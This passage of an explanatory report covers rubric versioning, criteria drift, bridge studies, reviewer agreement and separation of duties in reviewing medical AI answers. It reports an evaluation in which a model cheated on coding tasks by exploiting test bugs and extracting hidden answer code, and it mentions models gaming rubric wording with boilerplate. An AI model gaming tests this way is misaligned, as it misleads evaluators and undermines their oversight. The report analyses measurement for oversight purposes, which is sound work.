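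Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants had a criterion that the extracted items should be proper nouns, and at first they rejected any output with an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted only most of the items to be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that some outputs repeated a hashtag such as #justdoit while others named the company without the symbol, and became unsure what the rule about hashtags should be.

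Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but must grade outputs to find their criteria. One participant twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, to be consistent with earlier marks.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because the participants were adapting them to what this particular model produced, and a new model or prompt could restart the process. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep unsettling the standards. Their evidence is thin, as they partly acknowledge. They recruited nine volunteers through Twitter for a single short session and did not follow anyone through months of real use.

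A longer project supports them. Dao, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *PrionNER*, describe how two annotators labelled medical terms in 317 research abstracts on prion diseases, a group of rare and fatal brain disorders. The annotators began with a pilot of 20 abstracts and wrote guidelines from it, but kept revising them. Dao and colleagues list seven changes:

- "Brain" became an anatomical location.
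- "Died" and "death" became complications.
- Scan sequences such as FLAIR moved from imaging tests to a category of their own.
- Points in time, such as "2013", became separate from durations, such as "12 months".
- Words such as "pathologically" began to count as mentions of an autopsy.
- In phrases such as "sensitivity of 61%", annotators now marked only "61%".
- The Heidenhain variant became a form of sporadic Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, the commonest prion disease.

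Each of these seemingly minor edits changes a label on an unaltered text, and would be a scoring change under the laboratory's rule.

Dao and colleagues then applied the later decisions to the earlier training labels, so that the whole dataset follows the final guidelines. This is sensible for a dataset, because its users want consistent labels. But the project had not kept the two annotators' training labels as separate frozen versions, so Dao and colleagues report no formal comparison between them. An oversight record should instead keep the original decision. If the laboratory updated Ben's "fail" to fit rubric 3.0, it would lose the record of what he decided.

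Criteria drift is therefore a good reason not to expect a final rubric, but it isn't a reason to avoid versioning. Versioning lets people change their minds as long as they write down the new rule before they apply it. Ana's new criterion is a case of drift, since she thought of it only after reading about answer 17. With numbered versions, the participant who marked outputs against their own judgment could have issued a new rule and regraded the earlier outputs under it. Greene doesn't expect finished instructions either, and gives a poor grade to companies that insist on guidelines for every eventuality.

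Versioning is less able to catch drift that nobody writes down. The criterion "the items are proper nouns" allows both the strict and the lenient reading, and a digest fixes only the rubric's text, so a reviewer could move from one reading to the other without the digest changing. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) compares two waves of human ratings of research ideas and warns that a system tuned to the first wave may be following outdated standards. Reviewers' written reasons for each criterion probably offer the best chance of noticing a shift in how they read it.

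### The cost of frequent revision

A criterion based on one striking answer may fit the others poorly. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which builds on work on criteria drift, points out that scoring rules must together account for every input, not just the ones that inspired them. Ana's new criterion 4 immediately raises such problems, because some answers give the doses in a table and some rightly recommend no drug.

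Each scoring change also takes time. Suppose the laboratory has people score 200 answers under both the old and the new text for each change, and one scoring takes six minutes. That makes 400 scorings, or 40 hours of work. The laboratory could easily manage this once a quarter, but doing it every week would occupy a full-time reviewer. Weekly changes would also divide a month's 10,000 answers among four or five versions, each with its own cases in progress, and reviewers would start to confuse the versions.

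A reasonable compromise is to let the criteria change freely during a pilot and less often afterwards. In the pilot, Chen and colleagues have several people label a set of judgments, purely to find unclear rules, and revise the guidelines until disagreement is acceptably low. In the formal stage, annotators must follow the finished version and may not invent rules. Disagreements about core concepts go to the project lead or an expert and are recorded in a file of difficult issues. Ana could keep a similar file and issue a new version every few months, or sooner to fix an error that could hurt somebody.

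### Public rubrics

Some organisations publish their criteria with a history of revisions. Google has people rate search results according to a long set of guidelines, and the Google (2025) edition has a change log as an appendix. According to Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search*, raters often compare results from the current system with those from a proposed improvement, and their ratings do not directly affect any page's position.

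Two revisions from 2025 show how much such a log can leave unclear. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025) reports that in January Google revised the sections on the lowest quality ratings to match its spam policies and expanded the guidance on how well a result meets a user's needs. This looks like a scoring change under the laboratory's rule.

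The log for September lists updated definitions of "YMYL", more examples, and minor changes such as corrected typos. YMYL stands for "Your Money or Your Life" and covers topics where a bad page could harm people, for instance in their health or finances. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) notes that the document grew by only one page. Google described the update as minor and the guidance as unchanged, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*. Google may be right, but a new definition can move a page into or out of a category that raters treat more strictly, and nobody can tell from the words "updated YMYL definitions" whether that happened.

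Outsiders need both versions of a rubric to check what changed. When Google revised its guidelines in September 2019, Search Engine Land's *Change log* compared the new edition with the one from May and described the differences. A consultant had pointed out the revision on Twitter.

OpenAI makes this comparison easier for its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. It is not a scoring rubric, but people can judge a model's answers against it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarise the update of 18 August 2026, which clarified how models should treat false premises, added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, removed outdated guidance, and made "a few other small changes and copy edits". That last phrase is as vague as anything in Google's log, but OpenAI has also published the Model Spec's source text in a public GitHub repository. The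 repository software identifies each saved version by a digest and can show the differences between any two line by line, so readers don't have to rely on the summary for versions that OpenAI saves there.

When a rubric is public, anyone who downloads a version can later show that its owner changed it, but people may also tailor their work to it. Consultants on search rankings study Google's guidelines closely, even though the ratings have no direct effect on rankings, and a supplier of medical answers would surely study Ana's rubric. The laboratory could instead publish only the digest of each version on the day it takes effect, and show the text to any inquiry that asks for it.

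## Can scores given under different rubric versions be compared?

Suppose the laboratory's pass rate falls after rubric 3.0 takes effect on 10 March. The model may be writing worse answers, or the stricter criterion 4 may be failing answers that would have passed in February. Nobody can tell which from the two pass rates alone, and changing a scoring rule can have a very large effect on scores.

### Three results from the same runs

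In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a person would need, not the time the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. It calculates the time horizon from how consistently the model finishes each task.

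The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
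|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behavior was the same in all three rows. The difference is so large partly because few tasks are long enough to give a precise estimate. If the model succeeds at most of the day-long tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than any METR tested. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

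METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so two results scored under the same rule may still not be comparable.

Transformer places 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. That comparison is reasonable if METR applied its standard rule to all three models. Comparing the 270 hours with the other models' standard results would be wrong, because those results count cheating attempts as failures.

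### Why did the leader of ARC-AGI-3 change?

A change of rule can also seem to explain more than it does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that gives players no instructions, so they must discover the rules and the goal by playing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, scores each level that a model completes by comparing its number of actions, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$:

$$S = \min\left(1, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

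Later levels of a game count more, and the total score is the average over all games. In the March version of the paper, the baseline was the second-lowest number of actions among the people who tried the game.

On 14 April the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, changed two parts of this rule, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The baseline became the median player's number of actions, and the cap on a level's score rose from 1 to 1.15. The foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the reasons. The old baseline penalised players for bad luck, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice could put the lowest number of actions out of reach. Under the old cap, a player who missed the baseline on one level scored below 100% overall, even after easily beating it on every other level.

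The new baseline can change a score considerably. Suppose the second-best person finishes a level in 10 actions, the median person in 20 and a model in 100. The model's score for the level rises from $(10/100)^2$, or 1%, to $(20/100)^2$, or 4%, for the same performance.

People can also apply the new cap in two ways, before or after squaring the ratio. The March equation caps first, but the order makes no difference when the cap is 1. With a cap of 1.15, capping first would let a level earn up to $1.15^2$, or 132%. *Schema* (2026), a study that tests an AI agent on the public games, squares first, so a level can earn at most 115%, which fits ARC Prize's description.

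In the March version of the paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. In the April revision, Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%. These figures do not establish that the new rule put it ahead.

The new cap alone cannot explain the change in ranking. Even on the more generous reading, it can multiply a level's score by at most 1.32. That would have raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.25% to about 0.33%, still below Gemini's old score. The new baseline could have doubled the score, but if every baseline had risen by the same proportion, the models' scores would have risen together and Gemini would have stayed first. The baselines may have risen more on the levels that Claude Opus 4.6 completed, or ARC Prize may have run the models again and got different results.

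ARC Prize puts the net effect of the changes at half a percentage point for both people and AI. That figure cannot apply to every model, because Claude Opus 4.6 gained only a quarter of a point. ARC Prize also replaced 15 of the public games that day and identified each old and new version by a short digest. The replacements don't explain the change of leader either, because the leaderboard uses a separate, unpublished set of games. To find the cause, somebody would have to score the same runs under both rules, level by level.

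Models have since far exceeded these low scores, and other differences in how ARC Prize tests them now matter more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The two runs also used different reasoning settings.

### Old biopsies, new grades

Cancer statistics have the same problem. Pathologists give prostate cancer a Gleason score from 2 to 10, based on how abnormal the tissue looks under a microscope. A higher score means a worse outlook.

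*Low‐risk prostate lesions*, a review of evidence on whether the mildest cases should still be called cancer, includes a 2005 study by Albertsen of 1,858 American biopsies first graded between 1990 and 1992. A single pathologist with expertise in the prostate graded them again between 2002 and 2004, and gave a higher score to 171 (38%) of the 454 biopsies that had originally scored 6.

Such a change affects survival statistics even though it affects no patient. The following numbers are invented. Suppose 40 of 100 patients with a score of 6 move up to 7, and that their outlook is worse than that of the other sixes but better than that of the original sevens:

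| Group | Ten-year survival, old grades | Ten-year survival, new grades |
|---|---|---|
| Score 6 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Score 7 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 76 of 140 (54%) |
| All patients | 130 of 200 (65%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |

Survival appears to improve in both groups, even though the same people lived and died. A hospital that compared recent patients with a score of 6 to patients given that score in 1991 could credit a new treatment with an improvement that came from a change in grading.

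The laboratory could make this mistake with its training data. Under a stricter rubric, the weakest passing answers become failures, and they may well be better than the answers that had already failed. Doctors who inspect a sample from each group would then find fewer errors in both, even though the model had not improved.

Albertsen's design does not separate the change in practice from the change of reader. The pathologist who regraded the biopsies may have been stricter than the original ones, whose number and training the review does not specify. *Race, tumor location, and disease progression among low‐risk prostate cancer patients* has a similar limitation because the reader may have changed along with the written rules. In that study, one pathologist regraded surgically removed prostates under rules from 2014, and 200 patients, or 36%, moved up from a score of 6.

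### A bridge study of rubric 3.0

A bridge study means scoring one sample under both the old and the new rubric to measure what the change did. Suppose the laboratory draws 200 answers at random from those of February and has people score all of them under 2.1 and under 3.0:

| | Pass under 3.0 | Fail under 3.0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass under 2.1 | 84 | 36 | 120 |
| Fail under 2.1 | 6 | 74 | 80 |
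| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The pass rate falls from 60% to 45%, a change of −15 percentage points. The 158 answers with the same verdict under both versions contribute nothing to this change, which comes entirely from the $b = 36$ answers that moved from pass to fail and the $c = 6$ that moved the other way. With $n = 200$ answers, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\frac{c-b}{n} \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{(b+c)-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

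The square root is $\sqrt{42 - 4.5}$, or about 6.12, which gives −0.15 ± 0.06. Rubric 3.0 therefore lowers the pass rate by 9 to 21 points.

Scoring the same answers under both versions makes the result more precise. With 200 answers for version 2.1 and a different 200 for version 3.0, the same pass rates would have given an interval from about −25 to −5. The laboratory would have needed about 520 answers in each set to match the bridge study's precision.

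In the study, 36 of the 120 answers that pass under 2.1 (30%) failed, which also contradicts Ana's forecast of about 4%.

Six answers moved from fail to pass, although version 3.0 changed only criterion 4 and made it stricter. This could not have happened if people had applied both 2.1 and 3.0 correctly, so at least one of the two scores for each of these answers must be a mistake. Some of the 36 changes from pass to fail are probably mistakes too. If inconsistent scoring reversed passes as often as it reversed failures (6 of 80, or 7.5%), it would account for nine of the 36. That leaves 27 answers, or 22.5% of the 120, which is still far more than Ana expected.

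This correction is a guess. The laboratory could measure the inconsistency by having people score some answers twice under rubric 2.1.

If Ben scored everything under 2.1 and Chi everything under 3.0, the study would have the same weakness as Albertsen's, because nobody could tell whether a difference in scores came from the rubric or the scorer. If Ben scores each answer under both versions on the same afternoon, he will remember his first verdict. It would be better for the same people to score each answer under both versions some weeks apart, with half of the answers scored first under 2.1 and half under 3.0. The sample must also resemble the answers the laboratory will apply the result to. A sample of disputed cases would probably exaggerate the change.

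### What to do with the old scores

Once the laboratory knows the size of the change, it still has to decide what to do with the scores from before 10 March:

| Choice | Suitable for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as they are | Judging past decisions | Somebody draws old and new scores as one trend |
| Rescore the old answers under 3.0 | A small number of answers that still matter | High cost, and missing material |
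| Convert the old totals | Comparing months | The conversion may not fit other months |
| Mark the two series as not comparable | Cases where no bridge study is possible | The long-term trend is lost |

Rescoring gives the most direct comparison, but it can take a lot of time. METR could calculate three time horizons from the same runs because it knew which ones the model had cheated in. If the laboratory had recorded a score for each criterion and changed only the formula that combines them, it could likewise recalculate every old result. If it changed the rubric's wording, a person would have to read each answer again. At six minutes each, a month's 10,000 answers would take 1,000 hours.

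Converting the totals is cheaper but easy to do badly. It would be simplest to subtract 15 points from every old pass rate, but the change depends on how many answers passed in the first place. In the bridge study, 70% of the old passes (84 of 120) and 7.5% of the old failures (6 of 80) passed under 3.0. In a month when 6,000 of 10,000 answers passed under 2.1, the laboratory would expect this many passes under 3.0:

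$$0.70 \times 6000 + 0.075 \times 4000 = 4500$$

That is 45%, or 15 points lower. In a month with 8,000 passes, the same calculation gives 5,750, a fall of 22.5 points. Even this calculation assumes that the two percentages stay the same from month to month. If January's answers were longer and gave doses further from the recommendations, more of them would have failed under rubric 3.0.

Conversion is also unsuitable for individual answers. An answer that passed under the old rubric has roughly a 70% chance of passing under 3.0, but recording answer 17 as "70% pass" would be wrong, because anyone who reads the answer can see that it fails.

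When the old answers no longer exist, or the rubric has changed almost completely, the honest choice is to mark the series as not comparable. A chart would then have a gap in the line on 10 March, with a note of both versions. The reader loses the long-term trend, but a line joining the two sets of scores would not have shown a real one.

Whichever choice the laboratory makes, a new score should never replace an old one. Like a correction, it goes into the log as a new entry, which records rubric 3.0, the date and the purpose of the rescoring. Without the purpose, the laboratory's software might treat a comparison score like any other verdict, mark answer 17 as failed and remove it from the training data before anyone had decided to do so.

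A replacement would also hide the difference between a mistake and a change of rule. Investigators should first judge Chi's ruling by rubric 2.1, the version then in force, under which the "pass" is right. They can then ask Ana and whoever approved 2.1 whether it was a sensible rule.

### Drift under an unchanged text

A bridge study compares two rubric texts, but scores can also shift while the text stays the same. This may have happened with Gleason scores. The International Society of Urological Pathology formally modified the grading system in 2005, according to *Clinical Validation of the 2005 ISUP Gleason Grading System* (Faraj, Bezerra and colleagues, 2016). The second reading of Albertsen's biopsies took place before then, so the revision cannot have caused the higher grades. They may have come from a gradual shift in practice, the new reader or both.

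Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, discuss this problem for models in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives scores for them and adjusts so as to score higher. When the scores come from a rubric, Shan and Shao use the term "semantic drift" for a change in the meaning of a criterion whose wording stays the same. They suggest three causes:

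- The answers change. "Factual accuracy" means something different for a model that is mostly right than for one that is mostly wrong.
- The model learns to satisfy the wording of a criterion but not its purpose, for instance with boilerplate phrases.
- The scorer changes, as when developers update an automated judge during training.

Their evidence for the first cause, drift under an unchanged text, is weaker than they suggest. They cite EvoLM, a system whose criteria developed from a vague "Ensure mathematical accuracy" into specific facts, such as the correct answer to one problem. But EvoLM changed the text of its criteria, so it is an example of revision, not drift.

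Shan and Shao propose a way to measure drift. Developers keep a fixed and varied set of prompts and responses, score it at the start, and score it again at intervals during training. For a criterion $c_k$ at time $t$,

$$\text{Drift}(c_k, t) = 1 - \text{corr}(s_t, s_0)$$

where $s_0$ stands for the original scores and $s_t$ for the later ones. The correlation can be Spearman's, which compares how the two sets of scores rank the responses. If the ranking is identical, the correlation is 1 and the drift is zero. When the correlation falls below a chosen threshold, people audit the scoring or the developers generate a new rubric. Shan and Shao say that nobody has yet validated the measure empirically.

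The measure has a serious blind spot. Suppose the laboratory scores five reference answers from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more is a pass:

| Reference answer | Original score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 1 |

Every score has fallen by one point. The ranking is unchanged, so the correlation is still 1 and the measured drift is zero, but the number of passes has dropped from three to one. This may be the most important kind of drift for an oversight record, because it changes which answers the laboratory accepts.

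The laboratory should therefore also calculate the average difference between the old and new scores, which is −1 in this example. If a reviewer later gave answer A a 2 and answer E a 5, and left the others alone, two verdicts would be reversed. The correlation would reveal that change, but the average difference would stay the same, so the laboratory needs both measures.

A fixed set also cannot detect every cause that Shan and Shao list. Since the reference responses never change, their scores change only if the scorer does. A model could learn to write boilerplate that an unchanged judge rewards, and the measured drift would remain zero. To detect that, people have to read a fresh sample of the model's answers and compare their verdicts with the judge's.

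### Reference answers and agreement between reviewers

Human reviewers can drift too, so the laboratory could set aside 40 reference answers, keep their full text, and have reviewers score some of them each month among their ordinary work. Albertsen's biopsies were in effect such a reference set, although a different person scored them the second time. The laboratory can avoid that weakness by comparing each reviewer's scores with their own earlier ones, as long as the reviewer doesn't recognise the answers. To make recognition less likely, it might give each reviewer a different part of the set each month and wait half a year before repeating an answer.

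Forty reference answers will reveal only a large drift. If the same proportion of verdicts changed as in the bridge study, the interval would be about ±13 points instead of ±6. The set also becomes outdated as the model's answers change. For example, if later answers include tables and the reference answers do not, reviewers could drift in how they treat tables without anyone noticing. The laboratory can add new reference answers while it continues to use the old ones. When version 3.0 takes effect, reviewers need to rescore the set under it, because a comparison with scores under 2.1 would mix drift with the effect of the new rubric.

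Another check is to have two reviewers score the same answers independently. The simplest figure is the share of answers on which they agree, but it can flatter them. If Ben and Chi each passed 95% of answers at random, they would still agree on about 90.5%, because $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

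Here $p_o$ is the agreement observed and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose Ben and Chi each pass 60 of 100 answers and agree on 80. By chance they would agree on $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, or 52%, so kappa is $(0.80 - 0.52)/(1 - 0.52)$, or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Kappa can change when a new rubric version lowers the pass rate, even if reviewers disagree on just as many answers, because the agreement expected by chance depends on the pass rate. The laboratory should therefore report kappa and the pass rate separately for each version.

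A fall in agreement under one version suggests that reviewers have begun to read a criterion in different ways, and their scores for each criterion will show which. Steady agreement is less informative. If Ben and Chi both begin to accept "a low dose" where criterion 4 requires the maximum daily dose, they will agree as often as before. Their scores on the reference answers could reveal the change if one of those answers has that fault.

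## Which steps of a review must be done by different people?

Chi's ruling of 5 March settled the dispute about answer 17 and also put the answer into the training data, because the data pipeline acted on the ruling automatically. Nobody else had to agree, so even a ruling made only to get one more answer into the data would have taken effect, and nothing in the log would have looked unusual.

Separation of duties is meant to prevent this. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included a version of it in their 1975 principles for designing secure computer systems. They argued that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one, because different people can hold the keys, and then one mistake or one dishonest keyholder is not enough to open it. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson made separation of duties one of the two foundations of their model of commercial security, which is concerned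 with fraud and error more than with secrecy. (The other was to let people change data only through approved procedures.)

Purchasing is the usual example. *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (Crampton, Gutin and Yeo, 2012) describes a process in which one person signs for a delivery and another must countersign before anyone may approve the payment. An employee who did all three steps could pay an invented supplier for goods that never arrived.

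### Seven steps and 21 pairs

Seven steps matter in a review: writing the rubric, selecting the cases, reviewing them, adjudicating, approving the release, administering the log and auditing the whole. Adjudication is a further person's ruling on a disputed or appealed review, which is what Chi gave. Release here means letting an answer into the training data. Seven steps form 21 pairs, and a person who holds both steps of a pair could do the following unnoticed:

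| Steps held by one person | Possible abuse or error |
|---|---|
| Rubric and selection | Choose only cases that the rubric handles well |
| Rubric and review | Fill gaps in the wording from memory, so that nobody learns the text is unclear |
| Rubric and adjudication | Blame reviewers for faults in the criteria |
| Rubric and approval | Soften a criterion until enough answers pass |
| Rubric and log | Reword an old version and replace its digest |
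| Rubric and audit | Confirm that everyone followed the rubric without asking whether it was any good |
| Selection and review | Pick out a friend's answers and pass them |
| Selection and adjudication | Reopen only the failures, so that every correction adds a pass |
| Selection and approval | Send reviewers the best answers and release the rest on the strength of their scores |
| Selection and log | Drop an awkward case and erase its number |
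| Selection and audit | Audit only the cases known to be clean |
| Review and adjudication | Reject an appeal against their own verdict |
| Review and approval | Release an answer that nobody else has read |
| Review and log | Change a verdict once its consequences are known |
| Review and audit | Miss the same fault twice |
| Adjudication and approval | Overturn a "fail" in order to release the answer |
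| Adjudication and log | Remove the reviewer's reason, so that the ruling looks sound |
| Adjudication and audit | Find their own rulings correct |
| Approval and log | Release first and backdate the approval |
| Approval and audit | Certify that their own releases had every review they needed |
| Log and audit | Delete entries and report that the log is complete |

The rows about the log apply only to entries that no outside log head covers yet. Many of the other rows describe problems that can occur without bad intentions. For example, Ana knows what she meant by criterion 4, so when she reviews an answer herself, she may never notice that the criterion can be read another way.

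Some pairs of steps are more dangerous to combine than others. The worst pairs join a step with the one that checks it, as when a reviewer hears appeals against their own reviews. Writing the rubric and reviewing with it is probably the mildest combination, and it is useful in a pilot, because Ana discovers what her criteria miss by applying them. A laboratory that banned all 21 combinations would need seven people for every case, and few could staff that.

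### Exclusions for a role and exclusions for a case

The laboratory can ban a combination of roles permanently or only within one case. Under a permanent ban, no reviewer may ever adjudicate. If the ban applies only within a case, Ben may adjudicate any answers he did not review.

Software can enforce a fixed exclusion using only the staff list. To enforce an exclusion that applies case by case, it also needs a record of who has already done which steps, so the rule is only as reliable as the log. Crampton and colleagues describe the first kind of policy as history-independent and the second as history-dependent.

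Fixed exclusions require more people than exclusions per case, but they prevent reviewers from adjudicating each other's work. If Ben and Chi adjudicate each other's reviews, each has a reason to go easy on the other. A sensible mixture would permanently exclude the log administrator and the auditor from all other steps, and require different people to review, adjudicate and approve each case.

In software, these rules become conditions on how an answer may move from one state to the next. For simplicity, suppose that every answer goes through adjudication:

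| From | To | Who may make the move |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | Reviewed | A reviewer who did not write the rubric |
| Reviewed | Adjudicated | An adjudicator who did not review this answer |
| Adjudicated | Approved | An approver who did not adjudicate this answer |
| Approved | In the training data | The pipeline, once it has found entries for all the earlier moves |

When Chi presses "approve", the software looks up who adjudicated the answer and refuses if it was Chi. In March the laboratory had no "approved" state, so answer 17 went straight into the training data after Chi's ruling. The software must also compare people rather than account names, because otherwise Chi could use a second account, such as one set up for testing, to approve a ruling made from the first.

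### A case that nobody can finish

Rules that are reasonable one by one can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose that only Ana may write the rubric, Ana or Ben may review, Ben or Chi may adjudicate, and only Chi may approve. Each step must go to someone other than the person who did the step before. There are four ways to fill the steps with qualified people, and each breaks a rule:

| Writes | Reviews | Adjudicates | Approves | What goes wrong |
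|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | Ben | Chi | Ana reviews under her own rubric |
| Ana | Ana | Chi | Chi | Ana does the same, and Chi approves Chi's own ruling |
| Ana | Ben | Ben | Chi | Ben adjudicates his own review |
| Ana | Ben | Chi | Chi | Chi approves Chi's own ruling |

The laboratory may not notice this until it has done most of the work. Ana writes, Ben reviews, Chi adjudicates, and the case stops at approval. According to *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017), an administrator can then either give somebody an extra permission, which breaks the policy, or cancel the case, which stops the business. Dos Santos and Ranise prefer to make sure beforehand that no case can get stuck this way.

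The laboratory therefore lets Dee adjudicate too. Now one assignment works: Ana writes, Ben reviews, Dee adjudicates and Chi approves. But after Ben's review, the rules allow either Chi or Dee to adjudicate. If Chi opens the case first, software that checks only the next step will let Chi adjudicate, and nobody will be left to approve the case. Before giving a case to Chi, the software has to check whether the remaining people could finish it. To do this, Crampton and colleagues treat each completed step as one that only the person who did it was qualified to do, then search again for a full assignment.

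### The workflow satisfiability problem

Researchers call this search the workflow satisfiability problem. Wang and Li (2007), in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, ask whether a given set of people can complete a workflow without breaking any of its rules. Write $\pi(s)$ for the person who does step $s$, and $A$ for the list of steps paired with people qualified to do them. If all the rules are separations, an assignment is valid when

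$$(s, \pi(s)) \in A \text{ for every step } s, \quad \text{and} \quad \pi(s) \neq \pi(s') \text{ for every separated pair } s, s'$$

Rules can also take other forms. In Wang and Li's example, a university submits a grant proposal, and a different person must do each of four steps: preparing the proposal, drawing up the budget, checking the proposal against regulations and reviewing the accounts. The reviewers must have no conflict of interest with the person who prepared the proposal, and whoever reviews the accounts must also submit it. This last requirement does the opposite of separation by assigning two steps to the same person.

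Wang and Li prove that the problem is NP-complete, and that it remains NP-complete even when every rule only requires two steps to be done by different people. Anyone can check a proposed assignment quickly, but no known method is guaranteed to find a valid one quickly in every case. The difficulty is the same as in colouring a graph so that linked points have different colours, with the steps as points and the people as colours. With 50 people and seven steps, there are $50^7$ possible assignments, or about 781 billion.

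Checking whether the available people can complete every step without breaking the rules can take a lot of computation, but Wang and Li point out that the hard cases have far more steps than people, which is rare in real organisations. When the rules only require that certain steps be done by the same person or by different people, the running time can rise steeply with the number of steps, but it grows only in proportion to the size of the rest of the problem. Crampton and colleagues found faster methods, and proved that in one important special case a program can first shrink the problem until it has no more people than steps. Dos Santos and Ranise cite experiments on workflows of up to 30 tasks in which specialised methods coped but a general-purpose solver ran out of memory. A laboratory whose review has seven steps can therefore check for dead ends before a case begins.

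Crampton and colleagues also suggest testing a set of rules before hiring anyone, by finding the smallest number of people who could finish the work if everyone were qualified for every step. The four steps above would need only two people. Ana could write the rubric and adjudicate, while Ben reviews and approves. The software would accept this because no two neighbouring steps share a person, yet Ben would be releasing answers he had passed himself and Ana would be ruling on complaints about her own criteria. The rule is too weak to exclude these combinations, so it must require four different people.

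### When somebody is away

With Dee's help, the laboratory can assign the steps in exactly one valid way. Open cases can continue without Ana once she has written the rubric, but they stop if Ben, Chi or Dee is ill.

Suppose the laboratory hires Eva, who is qualified to review, adjudicate and approve, and also adopts the stricter rule that nobody may do two steps of the same case. It can now cope with any one absence:

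| Absent | Reviews | Adjudicates | Approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or Eva | Ben | Dee | Chi |
| Ben | Eva | Dee | Chi |
| Chi | Ben | Dee | Eva |
| Dee | Ben | Eva | Chi |

Wang and Li call this static resilience, which means the workflow can still finish if up to a given number of people are missing from the start. They define two more demanding kinds. Under decremental resilience, people may drop out during a case and don't return to it. Under dynamic resilience, they may leave and come back, as long as no more than the given number are away at any moment.

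Eva's arrival gives the laboratory static and decremental resilience to one absence, but not dynamic resilience. Suppose Ben is ill on Monday, so Eva reviews an answer. On Wednesday everyone is in, and Dee adjudicates. On Friday Chi is on leave. Only Chi and Eva may approve answers, and Eva can't approve this one because she reviewed it, so nobody can approve it that day even though only Chi is away.

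Fong's *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) presents these definitions as games in which an opponent removes people and the organisation tries to fill the steps. Even static resilience appears to be harder to check than satisfiability, because a program must find a valid assignment for every possible group of absentees. Someone can do this on paper for four people. Fong proves that the general problem belongs to a class one level above NP, and Wang and Li show that checking the other two kinds of resilience is probably harder still.

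The games do not include waiting as a move, but the laboratory could leave the answer until Chi returns. This is usually the right choice for training data.

### Small teams and emergencies

A team of three cannot assign each of the seven steps to a different person, but it can choose which risks to keep. Software can select the cases at random and log the draw, and somebody at the partner hospital can do the audit. If Ana then writes the rubric and administers the log, Ben reviews, and Chi adjudicates and approves, only two of the 21 possible pairs of steps are still done by the same person. The hospital can limit the risk from Ana's pair by receiving log heads every evening, so that she has less than a day to rewrite anything. It can limit the risk from Chi's pair by auditing every case in which Chi overturned a "fail".

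Sometimes a decision cannot wait, and a rule without exceptions then encourages people to borrow each other's passwords, which puts the wrong name in the log. The review tool should instead let one person break the rule openly. That person would record in the log which rule they broke, why, and who was unavailable, and name an uninvolved person who must review the decision by a fixed date. Such an entry is a narrow form of the risk waiver that Ojewale and colleagues describe. If exceptions occur every week, the laboratory has too few people or a bad rule.

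Letting one person act alone makes more sense for stopping something than for starting it. If a released model begins to recommend dangerous doses, one person should be able to switch it off immediately and justify the decision later. Adding an answer to the training data is hardly ever that urgent.

### Does a second person catch more errors?

This section has so far assumed that involving a second person is worth the extra effort, and many rules are based on the same assumption. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires at least two people to verify certain biometric identifications, and many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Researchers have tested the hospital rule, and the results are discouraging.

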